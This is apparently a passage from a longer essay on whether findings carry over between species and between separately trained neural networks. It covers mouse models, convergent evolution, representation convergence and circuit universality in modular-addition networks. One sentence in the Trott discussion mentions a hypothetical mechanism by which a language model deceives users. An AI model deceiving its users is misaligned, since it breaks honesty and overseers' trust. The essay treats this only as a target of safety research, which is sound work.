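All the human and yeast gene pairs had been separate for the same billion years, so distance on the evolutionary tree cannot explain why some human genes worked in yeast and others did not. In terms of the earlier illustration, t was the same for every pair and only m differed, apparently by module. A biologist who knew only that the genes were related, and so predicted that each human gene would work in yeast, would have been wrong more often than right. Testing a few genes from the same module first could have made her predictions considerably more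 accurate.

The results fit less well with the rule of thumb that the most basic mechanisms change least. Copying DNA is among the most basic processes, yet none of the human genes from those two groups worked. This may be partly because proteins that have to fit together also change together. The proteasome, a large complex that breaks down unwanted proteins, may be an example. Human genes could replace 21 of the 28 parts the team tested, and the failures clustered among parts that touch one another. All the testable parts of one ring worked, while most of those in the adjoining ring failed. Changing a single amino acid in one of the failed human proteins was enough to make the yeast grow.

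A human gene can therefore do the same job as its yeast counterpart even if it fails to replace it. The proteasome, for example, breaks down proteins in both species, although some of its parts are no longer interchangeable. A successful swap shows only that the human protein can do what yeast needs in the laboratory, and the protein may do other things in a human cell.

The test also left out most genes that have several human counterparts. Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) studied those genes in *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* and found that the human copies had diverged in function. The earlier experiment had included a few such genes, including a yeast gene in the sterol pathway that only one of its two human counterparts could replace.

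### Do mice respond to injury as people do?

Mice are much more closely related to humans than yeast is, as the mouse and human lineages separated roughly 85 million years ago. But medical researchers usually want to predict how a whole animal will respond to a disease or a drug, not just what a single protein does, and how well findings at that level have carried over is much more disputed.

Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, studied severe inflammation, for which nearly 150 clinical trials of candidate treatments had failed. They used measurements of gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with serious injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared these with measurements from mice that had been injured, burned or given the toxin.

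They selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in one of the human groups and that passed a strict statistical test. Of these, 4,918 had a counterpart that had been measured in mice. They took the largest change in each gene under each condition and calculated R², the square of the correlation, for each pair of conditions.

In humans, gene responses to injuries and to burns correlated with an R² of 0.91, and 97 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction. Between any human condition and any mouse model, R² was at most 0.09, and 47 to 63 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The response lasted from one to six months or more in patients but no more than four days in mice.

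Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). They looked only at genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species, and found correlations between mice and humans of 0.43 to 0.68. Between 77 and 93 per cent of these genes changed in the same direction in both species.

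Both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 genes respond to injury in humans and only 200 of those respond in mice, 180 in the same direction as in humans. The other 800 do not respond in mice, but their measured activity still goes slightly up or down at random, so about 400 will appear to match. An analysis of all 1,000 genes would find that 58 per cent changed in the same direction, barely better than chance. An analysis of the 200 would find 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they fall within the ranges the two groups reported.

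The groups also used different measures, which made the gap look wider. Takao and Miyakawa reported an unsquared rank correlation, which compares the order of the genes rather than the size of the changes. Squaring their values gives 0.18 to 0.46, which is a fairer comparison with an R² of 0.09. But the choice of genes seems to matter more, because Seok and colleagues got similar results when they also calculated rank correlations.

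*Pick one* (2014) quotes Takao and Miyakawa attributing the earlier result purely to biased methods. They are partly right, because including genes that do not respond in mice will lower the correlation. But a gene that responds in humans and not in mice is a real difference between the species, and they exclude every such gene before making their comparison.

Their selection is also of little use for extrapolation. A researcher who has only mouse data cannot pick out the genes that changed in both species, because that requires the human results she is trying to predict. This is a version of the extrapolator's circle. She can instead start from the genes that changed in mice. When Seok and colleagues checked this approach, R² for the mouse data rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most.

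Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, avoided having to choose genes by including every gene they had measurements for. They grouped the genes into pathways involved in inflammation and asked whether the same pathways were more or less active in different studies. The pathways agreed significantly more than chance would predict in 57 per cent of comparisons between a human study and a mouse study, 96 per cent of those between two human studies, and only 47 per cent of those between two mouse studies.

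Mouse studies agreed with human studies about as often as they agreed with one another, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the experiments rather than from evolutionary distance. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or infected through a punctured gut, resembled most groups of patients quite closely, but mice given a bacterial toxin through a feeding tube did not. When Weidner and colleagues applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to a larger set of studies, nearly all the comparisons were significant, so the method could not distinguish good models from bad ones.

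Even well-chosen mice differ from human patients in important ways, despite their shared ancestry. Seok and colleagues note that most mouse strains die only at doses of 5 to 25 milligrams of bacterial toxin per kilogram of body weight, whereas 30 nanograms per kilogram, a dose more than a hundred thousand times smaller, has reportedly caused shock in humans. The burn patients had larger burns than the mice and also received drugs, fluids and surgery.

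The Mouse ENCODE consortium reported that gene activity in a mouse's heart resembled that in its liver or brain more than that in a human heart. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* reports that the geneticist Yoav Gilad questioned this, and that a reanalysis suggested mouse hearts resemble human hearts and mouse livers resemble human livers. The apparent difference between species may have been a batch effect, a difference caused by processing samples in separate groups.

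### The same result from different mechanisms

In the clock, homologous parts had taken on different jobs. Conversely, a trait sometimes stays much the same while the genes and interactions that produce it change, which biologists call developmental system drift. Light resets the clock in both flies and mammals, but through different proteins. If light could already reset the clock in their common ancestor, this is at least a similar case.

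Natural selection acts on what a mechanism achieves, so it can preserve a trait while some details of how organisms produce it change. In the earlier formula, the trait would then have a low rate of change and its mechanism a higher one. Biologists therefore cannot infer a shared mechanism from a shared trait alone, even when both species inherited the trait from the same ancestor.

But selection slows the drift. The Austin team simulated the evolution of two proteins that have to bind to each other. While selection maintained the binding, each protein could usually still bind to its partner's ancestral form after many changes, but the proteins soon lost this ability without that selection. Even with selection, many lineages eventually became incompatible with the ancestral partner.

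A mechanism can also vary while its basic plan stays the same. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million three-cell versions of a small nerve circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the cells' properties and the strengths of the connections between them. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

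The simulations show what is possible but don't measure how much real animals vary. If real circuits can vary in similar ways, researchers may learn little about the connection strengths in one lobster by measuring those in another of the same species, however recent their common ancestor. They would do better to extrapolate the rhythm or the general layout of the circuit than its exact settings. The same difficulty arises with trained networks, since language models can use different circuits for the same task.

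## What could take the place of ancestry in separately trained networks

Networks trained from different random weights inherit nothing from each other or from a common ancestor, so any similarity between them is convergence rather than homology, even if the match is exact. The weights can't detect curves or look up names before training, so if two such networks both contain a curve detector afterward, each developed it independently.

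Detailed similarity between two networks with millions of weights is still unlikely to be a coincidence. The obvious candidates for an explanation are the parts of the training setup that the networks share.

### The recipe as a common cause

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe training in general terms. Out of the set F of functions that the architecture can compute, a training program searches for the function f that minimises

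average of L(f, x) over the training data + R(f)

L is the objective, which measures the network's error on an example x. R is a penalty on complicated solutions. Developers may add it deliberately, or it may be a side effect of how the optimiser works.

Every part of this search could favour one solution over others. The data contain regularities that any successful network has to exploit. For example, in ordinary text, a first name that has appeared once with a surname is likely to appear with it again. Many transformers exploit this with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of the token that followed it. The objective determines which regularities are worth representing. A network trained to predict the next token benefits from looking up the surname, but one trained only to judge whether a film review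 is favourable gains little from it.

The architecture makes some solutions easier to reach than others. A convolutional image classifier applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so a curve detector that forms in response to one part of the picture also works in the rest. The optimiser can matter too, because many different settings of the weights fit the same data. It starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. If some solutions are easier to reach this way, separate runs will tend to find them.

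Extrapolating from these causes is harder than extrapolating from an ancestor. An early vertebrate had a backbone and passed it on, so a biologist just has to ask whether a given descendant has kept it. A training recipe only affects how likely a curve detector is to form, and researchers usually cannot tell how likely by reading the recipe.

### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues think that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways. They suggest three pressures that could be responsible. These are hypotheses, which their position paper supports mainly with general arguments.

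The *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate representations and each task rules out half of those that remain. About 31 would remain after five tasks, and about one after ten. Predicting the next token counts as many tasks, since it can require grammar, arithmetic or geography, depending on the text.

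The example assumes that each new task is as demanding as the last, but a task that resembles earlier ones may rule out hardly anything. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that convergence depends mainly on how diverse the tasks are and whether together they cover the structure underlying the data. If they do, networks could converge even under tight limits on energy or computation. Huh and colleagues are less confident, because such limits may favour shortcuts that serve one purpose and represent little else.

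The *capacity hypothesis* is that bigger models are more likely to share a representation. If there is a single best representation, two large networks could both come close to it even if their architectures differ, while two small networks may both be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. However, a large network can also fit the same data in many more ways, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a billion weights might detect dogs quite differently from one with a million.

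The argument that greater capacity makes networks more alike depends on the *simplicity bias hypothesis*, according to which training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in bigger models. Developers often add penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, but deep networks seem to favour simple fits even without them. If this bias is too weak, or if several solutions are about equally simple, larger size could make networks less alike.

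Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why networks that see different kinds of data might converge. They imagine a world made up of discrete events, each of which corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one piece of text. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together from those paired at random. It represents each observation as a vector, and the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) indicates how likely the pair is to be genuine. With enough data and successful training, the dot product equals, apart from a constant,

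log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose rain and umbrellas each account for 10 per cent of observations and the two make up 5 per cent of nearby pairs. Chance would give 1 per cent, so the value is log 5, about 1.6. Since images and text record the same events in this imaginary world, a network trained on either would arrive at the same value.

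Real observations leave out some information. A photograph cannot easily convey that someone believes in freedom of speech, and a sentence may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases, the amount of information two networks' inputs share limits how alike the networks can become.

The argument has a further gap for interpretability, because it fixes the dot products but not the vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks could represent the same inputs as similar and still have no matching neurons. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024), a set of teaching notes, also distinguishes similarity structures that converge from individual neurons that match across models. A circuit is more specific still, because it includes the steps by which a network computes its representations.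 Even if *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and other work on measuring such similarities led to full agreement that representations converge, researchers would still need to show that circuits do.

The multitask hypothesis is also weakest for the networks that are easiest to understand. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that must perform well on many tasks, and they do not expect a system that predicts protein structures to share much with one that keeps a car in its lane. A small transformer trained only on modular addition is just as specialised. The hypothesis therefore does not explain why two such networks would use the same algorithm, and finding that they use different ones would not be evidence against it.

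### How often would two runs agree?

A simple calculation shows how reliably a recipe must produce a solution before one network is a good guide to another. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that training ends in one of several types of solution, type i with probability pᵢ. Two independent runs both end in type i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they agree is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

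If there are two types with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, two runs agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If there are three types with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With these three types, a researcher who dissected one network and expected the next to work the same way would be wrong 62% of the time, even though the networks differed only in their seeds.

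She learns very little about which case she is in from studying one network. Every run ends in some solution, common or rare, so finding a particular type does not show that it is common unless she already had a reason to expect it. She learns much more from repeated runs. Five runs would all produce the same type with probability 0.59 in the 0.9-and-0.1 case and only 0.034 in the case with three types, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

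Ruling out a less common alternative takes many more runs. The Pythia suite includes nine seeds for each of several model sizes. If a second solution arose in 28 per cent of runs, a set of nine runs would miss it about one time in twenty. Finding the same circuit in all nine seeds is therefore good evidence that it is usual, but not that it is universal.

The estimate also applies only to the recipe that produced the runs. Suppose another recipe leads to the same two types of solution with the probabilities reversed, 0.1 and 0.9. Two runs of this recipe also agree with probability 0.82, but a run of one recipe agrees with a run of the other with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A thousand runs of the first recipe would give a precise estimate of its own probabilities but would not reveal the low agreement between recipes.

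Biologists can better judge whether a finding in one species will hold in another, because they can often estimate the rate of change and the time since the common ancestor. Nobody has an equivalent measure of distance between training recipes. Researchers could compare networks by their number of weights or the overlap in their training data, but they have no general reason to expect agreement to fall steadily as networks differ more on these measures. If the capacity hypothesis is right, two large networks with different architectures may even agree more than two small ones with the same architecture.

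Convergence has the advantage that the similarity it produces need not fade with time, whereas two lineages gradually lose what they inherited. If a problem has only one good solution, networks trained on it decades apart should both find it, but it is hard to know whether a problem has only one.

Separately trained networks have no ancestor, but their training recipes have something like a lineage because developers borrow architectures and methods from one another. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and that a design may succeed because it suits the available hardware. Such habits could make current networks resemble one another even if their tasks don't require it. In that case, a developer who abandoned the habits might get a very different network.

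### Convergence as evidence in biology

Biologists also make predictions from convergence, as when they expect an unstudied swimming animal to have fins. They infer the solution from the problem, and the inference is safer when the problem allows fewer solutions.

Convergence usually predicts shared function better than shared detail. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes in which a single lens focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. A biologist could expect the lens from optics, but not the orientation of the cells, which face away from the incoming light in vertebrates and towards it in octopuses. A circuit that an interpretability researcher finds in one network is more like the orientation of the cells than the lens, so a separately trained network may perform the same function with a different circuit.

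The philosopher Adrian Currie has defended using convergence as evidence about particular species, including extinct ones. If several lineages that faced the same demand evolved the same trait, this supports the hypothesis that the trait is a response to that demand, and so that another lineage facing it would have the trait too. The inference depends heavily on context, because what a lineage can evolve depends on how its members develop. It is therefore more secure between relatives, because they respond to selection with similar developmental resources.

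The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life could run again, the outcome would be radically different. Convergence, the repeated evolution of the same trait, seems to be evidence against this, but the philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal argue that not all cases count equally. If the lineages share developmental machinery, the trait may have recurred because of that machinery, which could itself be an accident of history. Convergence between lineages that develop very differently is better evidence that the outcome would recur.

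These views are compatible because they concern different inferences, and both apply to networks. To predict another run of the same recipe, a researcher should study runs of that recipe, because everything they share with the new run makes them more informative about it. But agreement between seeds, however many, is poor evidence that a task forces networks into a certain solution. To show that, she needs networks that differ in architecture, data and optimiser but still learn the same circuit. Agreement between Pythia and Mamba is evidence of this kind, though both models learned from the same text.

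### Are studied networks Krogh organisms?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry on model organisms considers whether deep networks could serve as model organisms in research on cognition and behaviour. Scientists already test artificial agents on navigation and object permanence, using tasks adapted from animal experiments. But according to the entry, the scope of such a network would be unclear because it lacks the evolutionary history that animals share. Researchers also only partly understand how these networks work, so it is hard to specify which systems the networks represent and in what respects.

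According to the entry, Hardalupas argued in a 2021 doctoral thesis that deep networks are better classed as Krogh organisms. Researchers choose a Krogh organism because an unusual feature makes one trait easier to study, and they usually don't generalise from it as they can from a model organism. The name comes from the physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is an animal in which they can be studied most conveniently. Krogh worked on lung function with Christian Bohr, who had introduced the tortoise to this research because its windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, making it easier to study each lung separately. The squid, with its giant axon, is another example.

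Hardalupas and the entry discuss networks that stand in for animals, and some of their reasons are weaker when one network stands in for another. Networks are made of the same kinds of parts and learn in similar ways, so researchers do not have to ask whether a brain and a computer program can share a mechanism. They can also define a group of networks exactly, for example as all runs of a published recipe. But the networks still lack a shared history, and defining a group exactly does not show that its members are alike. The worry about poorly understood mechanisms also remains, since it now applies to both the studied network and the one it stands in for.

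The comparison with Krogh organisms fits some networks better than others. Researchers choose a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition much as physiologists chose the squid axon, because they can see what is happening inside. But Krogh organisms tend to be unstandardised and to lack lasting infrastructure. In these respects GPT-2 is closer to the fruit fly, because anyone can download an exact copy and use tools that others have written for it.

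A finding in a Krogh organism, one chosen because it is convenient to study, may also hold in other organisms. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, had separate evidence that the squid's mechanism might be widespread. Likewise, the convenience of a small network is not evidence for or against extrapolating from it, so researchers have to look for that evidence in other networks.

How much evidence researchers need depends on how they plan to use the model. The entry describes the biologist Jessica Bolker's distinction between surrogates and exemplars. A surrogate substitutes for a specific target and has to respond to interventions as the target would. An exemplar represents a whole group, as zebrafish do for the embryonic development of vertebrates. A safety researcher who tests an intervention on a small model before applying it to a specific large one is using the small model as a surrogate.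 Someone who studies GPT-2 to learn how transformers work is using it as an exemplar and has to show that it is a typical transformer.

### What counts as the same circuit

Using the agreement formula requires researchers to tell when two runs have ended in the same solution. In a transformer, they cannot do this just by comparing components with the same label, because the order of attention heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five ways circuits in two networks can correspond.

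| Correspondence | What the circuits share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Both networks have heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and promote what followed it |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are in the network | The heads are in layer 3, or about halfway through the layers |
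| Relational | How they interact with other components | The heads use the output of heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Induction heads do well on most of these. They occur in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training, work with previous-token heads and tend to lie at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that researchers look for other mechanisms whose job they can define in terms of tokens and clearly helps with the training objective. This is reasonable advice for finding circuits that recur, but the circuits that matter most for safety may be less simple. The job of a mechanism for deceiving users, for example, would be much harder to define in terms of tokens.

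How often two training runs agree depends on what researchers count as a match. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads that attend most strongly to the previous token tend to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. If these outcomes were equally common, two runs would agree on the layer only half the time, even if both always had such heads. A claim that a circuit is universal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect the circuits are the same.

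Trott grants that functional correspondence is the minimum, and probably the only kind strictly necessary, but he thinks the other kinds make a match more convincing and differences more informative. The circadian clock supports this view, since light resets it in both flies and mammals but through different proteins. Relational correspondence probably matters most for extrapolating a circuit, because it concerns how the parts fit together.

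Another objection is that interpretability may not need general claims if it aims only to describe individual models. Trott accepts that generalisation would then be unnecessary, but points out that researchers in the field often state universal circuits as a goal. One could also object that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model, leaving nothing to extrapolate. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models similar to make sense of all the results. That is true, but it leaves much of the objection standing, because someone who can check a model directly and easily does not need a warrant for assuming what is inside it. The warrant would still matter to outsiders who cannot obtain a model's weights, and whenever a check is unreliable or takes too many resources.

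Trott tested his approach on previous-token heads in several sizes of Pythia, and he anticipates the complaint that this is a simple mechanism in a narrow group of models. He answers that generalisation should work there if it works anywhere. A good result in an easy case shows that the project is feasible, but gives little reason to expect the same in more complicated circuits or less similar models.

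The remaining objection is that most developers do not release multiple seeds or intermediate stages of training. Trott thinks the problem is worse than that, because developers train models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones. He recommends using models that do have such releases, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and hopes that researchers will eventually produce a typology, or "phylogeny", of models that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms, and in what respects. Biologists can infer their tree from fossils and DNA before they study a new mechanism, but interpretability researchers would have to compare mechanisms in many networks to work out which differences between training recipes matter. They would then have to test the typology on networks they had not used to build it.

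## Small networks whose learned algorithm is fully known

Researchers can tell relatively easily which solution a small network has learned for a mathematical task, because they can often work out the algorithm from the weights and compare it with the mathematically possible solutions. They can also test every possible input and repeat the training with many seeds.

Much of this work uses finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is the hours on a clock face under addition. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by carrying out one after the other. The network receives two elements and has to predict the result, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes as completing a multiplication table. For five objects the table has 14,400 entries. The paper trains the network on a random 40 per cent of them,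 and the network then has to fill in the other 8,640, which it cannot do if it has only memorised its training examples.

### An algorithm built from rotations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm that works for every finite group. It uses representations in the mathematical sense, which is narrower than the machine learning sense. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination.

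Addition modulo 5 is a small example. Numbers wrap round to 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. One representation turns each number into a rotation, with 72° for every unit. To add 3 and 4, a network using this representation would take three steps:

1. It looks up the rotations for 3 and 4, which are 216° and 288°.
2. It multiplies the two matrices, which adds the angles. The total is 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn.
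3. For each candidate answer c, it undoes the rotation for c and adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. This score equals 2 cos(144° − 72° × c), and it is highest at c = 2, where no rotation is left.

The network could also use steps of 144° instead of 72°, or both at once.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 72° steps | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
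| Score with 144° steps | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
| Both scores added | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Steps of either 72° or 144° give the right answer, and using both gives it by a wider margin. Three networks could therefore all add by rotation, one with 72° steps, one with 144° steps and one with both. Chughtai and colleagues would count this as weak universality, whereas strong universality would require all three to use the same step sizes.

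Other groups have representations of different sizes. The group of permutations of five objects has six, not counting the trivial one that treats all permutations alike. The smallest, called *sign*, assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. A network using only sign can determine whether the answer is even or odd, but not which permutation it is. The *standard* representation uses four-by-four matrices and is enough on its own to identify the answer.

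### What the trained networks had in common

Chughtai and colleagues first analysed a network trained on permutations of five objects. It was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention heads, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were never active. Together, the two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest of the variation did not increase its error.

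They then ablated parts of the neurons' activity. The intact network's loss, a measure of its error, was about 0.000002, whereas random guessing would give 4.8. Removing the part that encoded the combined permutation in the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55, and removing the corresponding part for the sign representation raised it to 0.0009. Removing the parts that encoded the two inputs separately made no difference. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the exact matrices that the algorithm predicts, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the network seems to have been computing a noisy version of those matrices.

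Next they trained MLPs and one-layer transformers on seven groups, using four random seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They concluded that all the networks used the algorithm. For each group, the learned representations accounted on average for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the weights that encode a network's inputs and outputs.

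The evidence is less clear for addition. When the experimenters kept only the algorithm's terms in the transformers trained on addition modulo 118, the average loss rose from below 0.000001 to about 0.25. That is still far better than guessing, but something outside the proposed algorithm must have contributed to the transformers' original performance.

The networks differed in which representations they learned. In 50 runs on the permutations of five objects that differed only in their seed, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Three others appeared less often, and the largest never appeared. Most runs ended with two representations, but some ended with more. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not always learn the others in order of size.

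Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn simpler representations more often, but this was only roughly true. The standard representation was more common than another of the same size that would have performed better with weights of the same total size. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

They took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They still hoped that a periodic table of features, like the one Olah and colleagues had imagined, might exist for realistic tasks. But if the table only listed the features a network could have, researchers would still have to look inside each network to see which ones it has.

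### A dispute about the same task

Other researchers soon questioned the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studies one-layer networks trained on permutations of five and six objects, and concludes that the networks use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to where the first object ends up. The paper recommends treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly.

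*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that neither account fully explains what the networks do, and proposes an explanation that combines them. It also sets a more demanding test, that a good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a small network's accuracy with less work than trying every input, for instance by using symmetries to cover many inputs at once. Trying every input also establishes the accuracy, but it requires no understanding of the network.

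The dispute casts more doubt on the 2023 claim that all the networks share an algorithm than on the evidence that seeds differ. The claim depends on Chughtai and colleagues having described the algorithm correctly. They identified each network's representations by comparing its outputs with the scores that each representation predicts, and the differences in outputs between seeds remain whichever account of the computation is right.

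### Clocks and pizzas

Even for addition, networks seemed to learn more than one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the *clock* algorithm, which adds angles as in the example above. Others used the *pizza* algorithm, which starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

For example, on a twelve-hour clock face, the average of the points at 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2. The average of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4, since 16 wraps round to 4. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the average is on. It needs absolute values to treat the two ends of a line alike, and ordinary neurons compute these easily. By contrast, the clock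 algorithm needs to multiply the inputs, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The algorithm's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by

|cos(half the angle between the two inputs)|

This factor is 1 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes, because two numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. One pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time when Zhong and colleagues left it a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three.

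Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on how much it could use attention. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a constant version that weights every token equally. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly normal attention learned the clock, with a sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention before they switched to the clock, possibly because extra width helps the other layers more than attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

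Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The threshold for counting as a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have had imperfect circles, but some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity and cites their study as part of its evidence. This description fits the networks Zhong and colleagues analysed closely, but not most of the networks they trained.

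### Are they the same algorithm?

Two 2025 papers with several authors in common argue that the contrast between clock and pizza is misleading. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), compares the networks' computation to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 3 determine its remainder after division by 6. For example, an odd number that leaves 2 when divided by 3 must leave 5 when divided by 6.

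The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron uses one step size, or frequency, and responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on the corresponding circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, under many training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts for networks that learn their own input encoding.

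They describe an abstract algorithm that clock and pizza circuits can carry out in very different ways, just as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently. This supports weak universality at a more general level than Zhong and colleagues considered, and is compatible with most of their findings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activity over all pairs of inputs. A clock should produce a circle, while a pizza should produce a filled disc. They found a disc in both kinds of network, including a supposed clock network downloaded from the 2023 study. They also prove that a circle cannot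 appear at this stage if the neurons have a certain simple form and treat the two inputs symmetrically, and their measurements suggest that most neurons meet both conditions.

An MLP that receives the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, forms a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all these networks learn either one universal shape or a projection of it.

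Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own statistics show that the two kinds of transformer are similar but not identical. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the two kinds differed by 0.02 to 0.03 in which inputs their neurons responded to most strongly, and each differed from the side-by-side MLP by 0.17 to 0.21. Even the smaller difference was too large to be chance. The transformers differed much more, by 0.78, on one of the 2023 study's two measures, which tests whether the output is equally sensitive to changes in the two inputs. Neither measure could sort every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained the two kinds with different learning rates and weight decay, which may account for some of the difference.

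The 2025 papers are strong evidence that clock and pizza networks have something in common, but they do not show that a circuit found in one kind of network will match a circuit in the other in detail. The original names are still in use. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard transformer for modular addition as a clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites clock and pizza as evidence that different architectures can lead to different solutions.

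Nguyen's main result concerns multiplication modulo 113, for which earlier researchers had reported a more complicated mechanism that used every frequency. He found that this was a consequence of listing the numbers in their usual order. Numbers can also be ordered by their exponents as powers of a fixed number, and multiplying them then means adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. This wraps round to 1 because there are only four exponents, so the answer is 2, the number with exponent 1. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the network he examined used just four frequencies, in the same way as a clock network.

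Two networks can therefore look unrelated until researchers find the right way to describe them. But Nguyen found this mechanism in only about 80 per cent of seeds, and its frequencies varied. If the other seeds lacked it, both networks would have it in only about 64 per cent of pairs of runs.

### Why the seeds differ, and whether language is similar

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the random seed determines which frequency each neuron learns. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows much faster than the others. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for groups in general, using a simplified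 training procedure.

Addition modulo a prime number also favours no frequency over another. Doubling every number modulo 113 leaves all the sums correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but it changes which frequency a network uses. Since this relabelling leaves the task unchanged, randomly initialised networks should learn all 56 frequencies equally often. If each network learned five of them at random, two networks would learn the same five about once in 3.8 million pairs.

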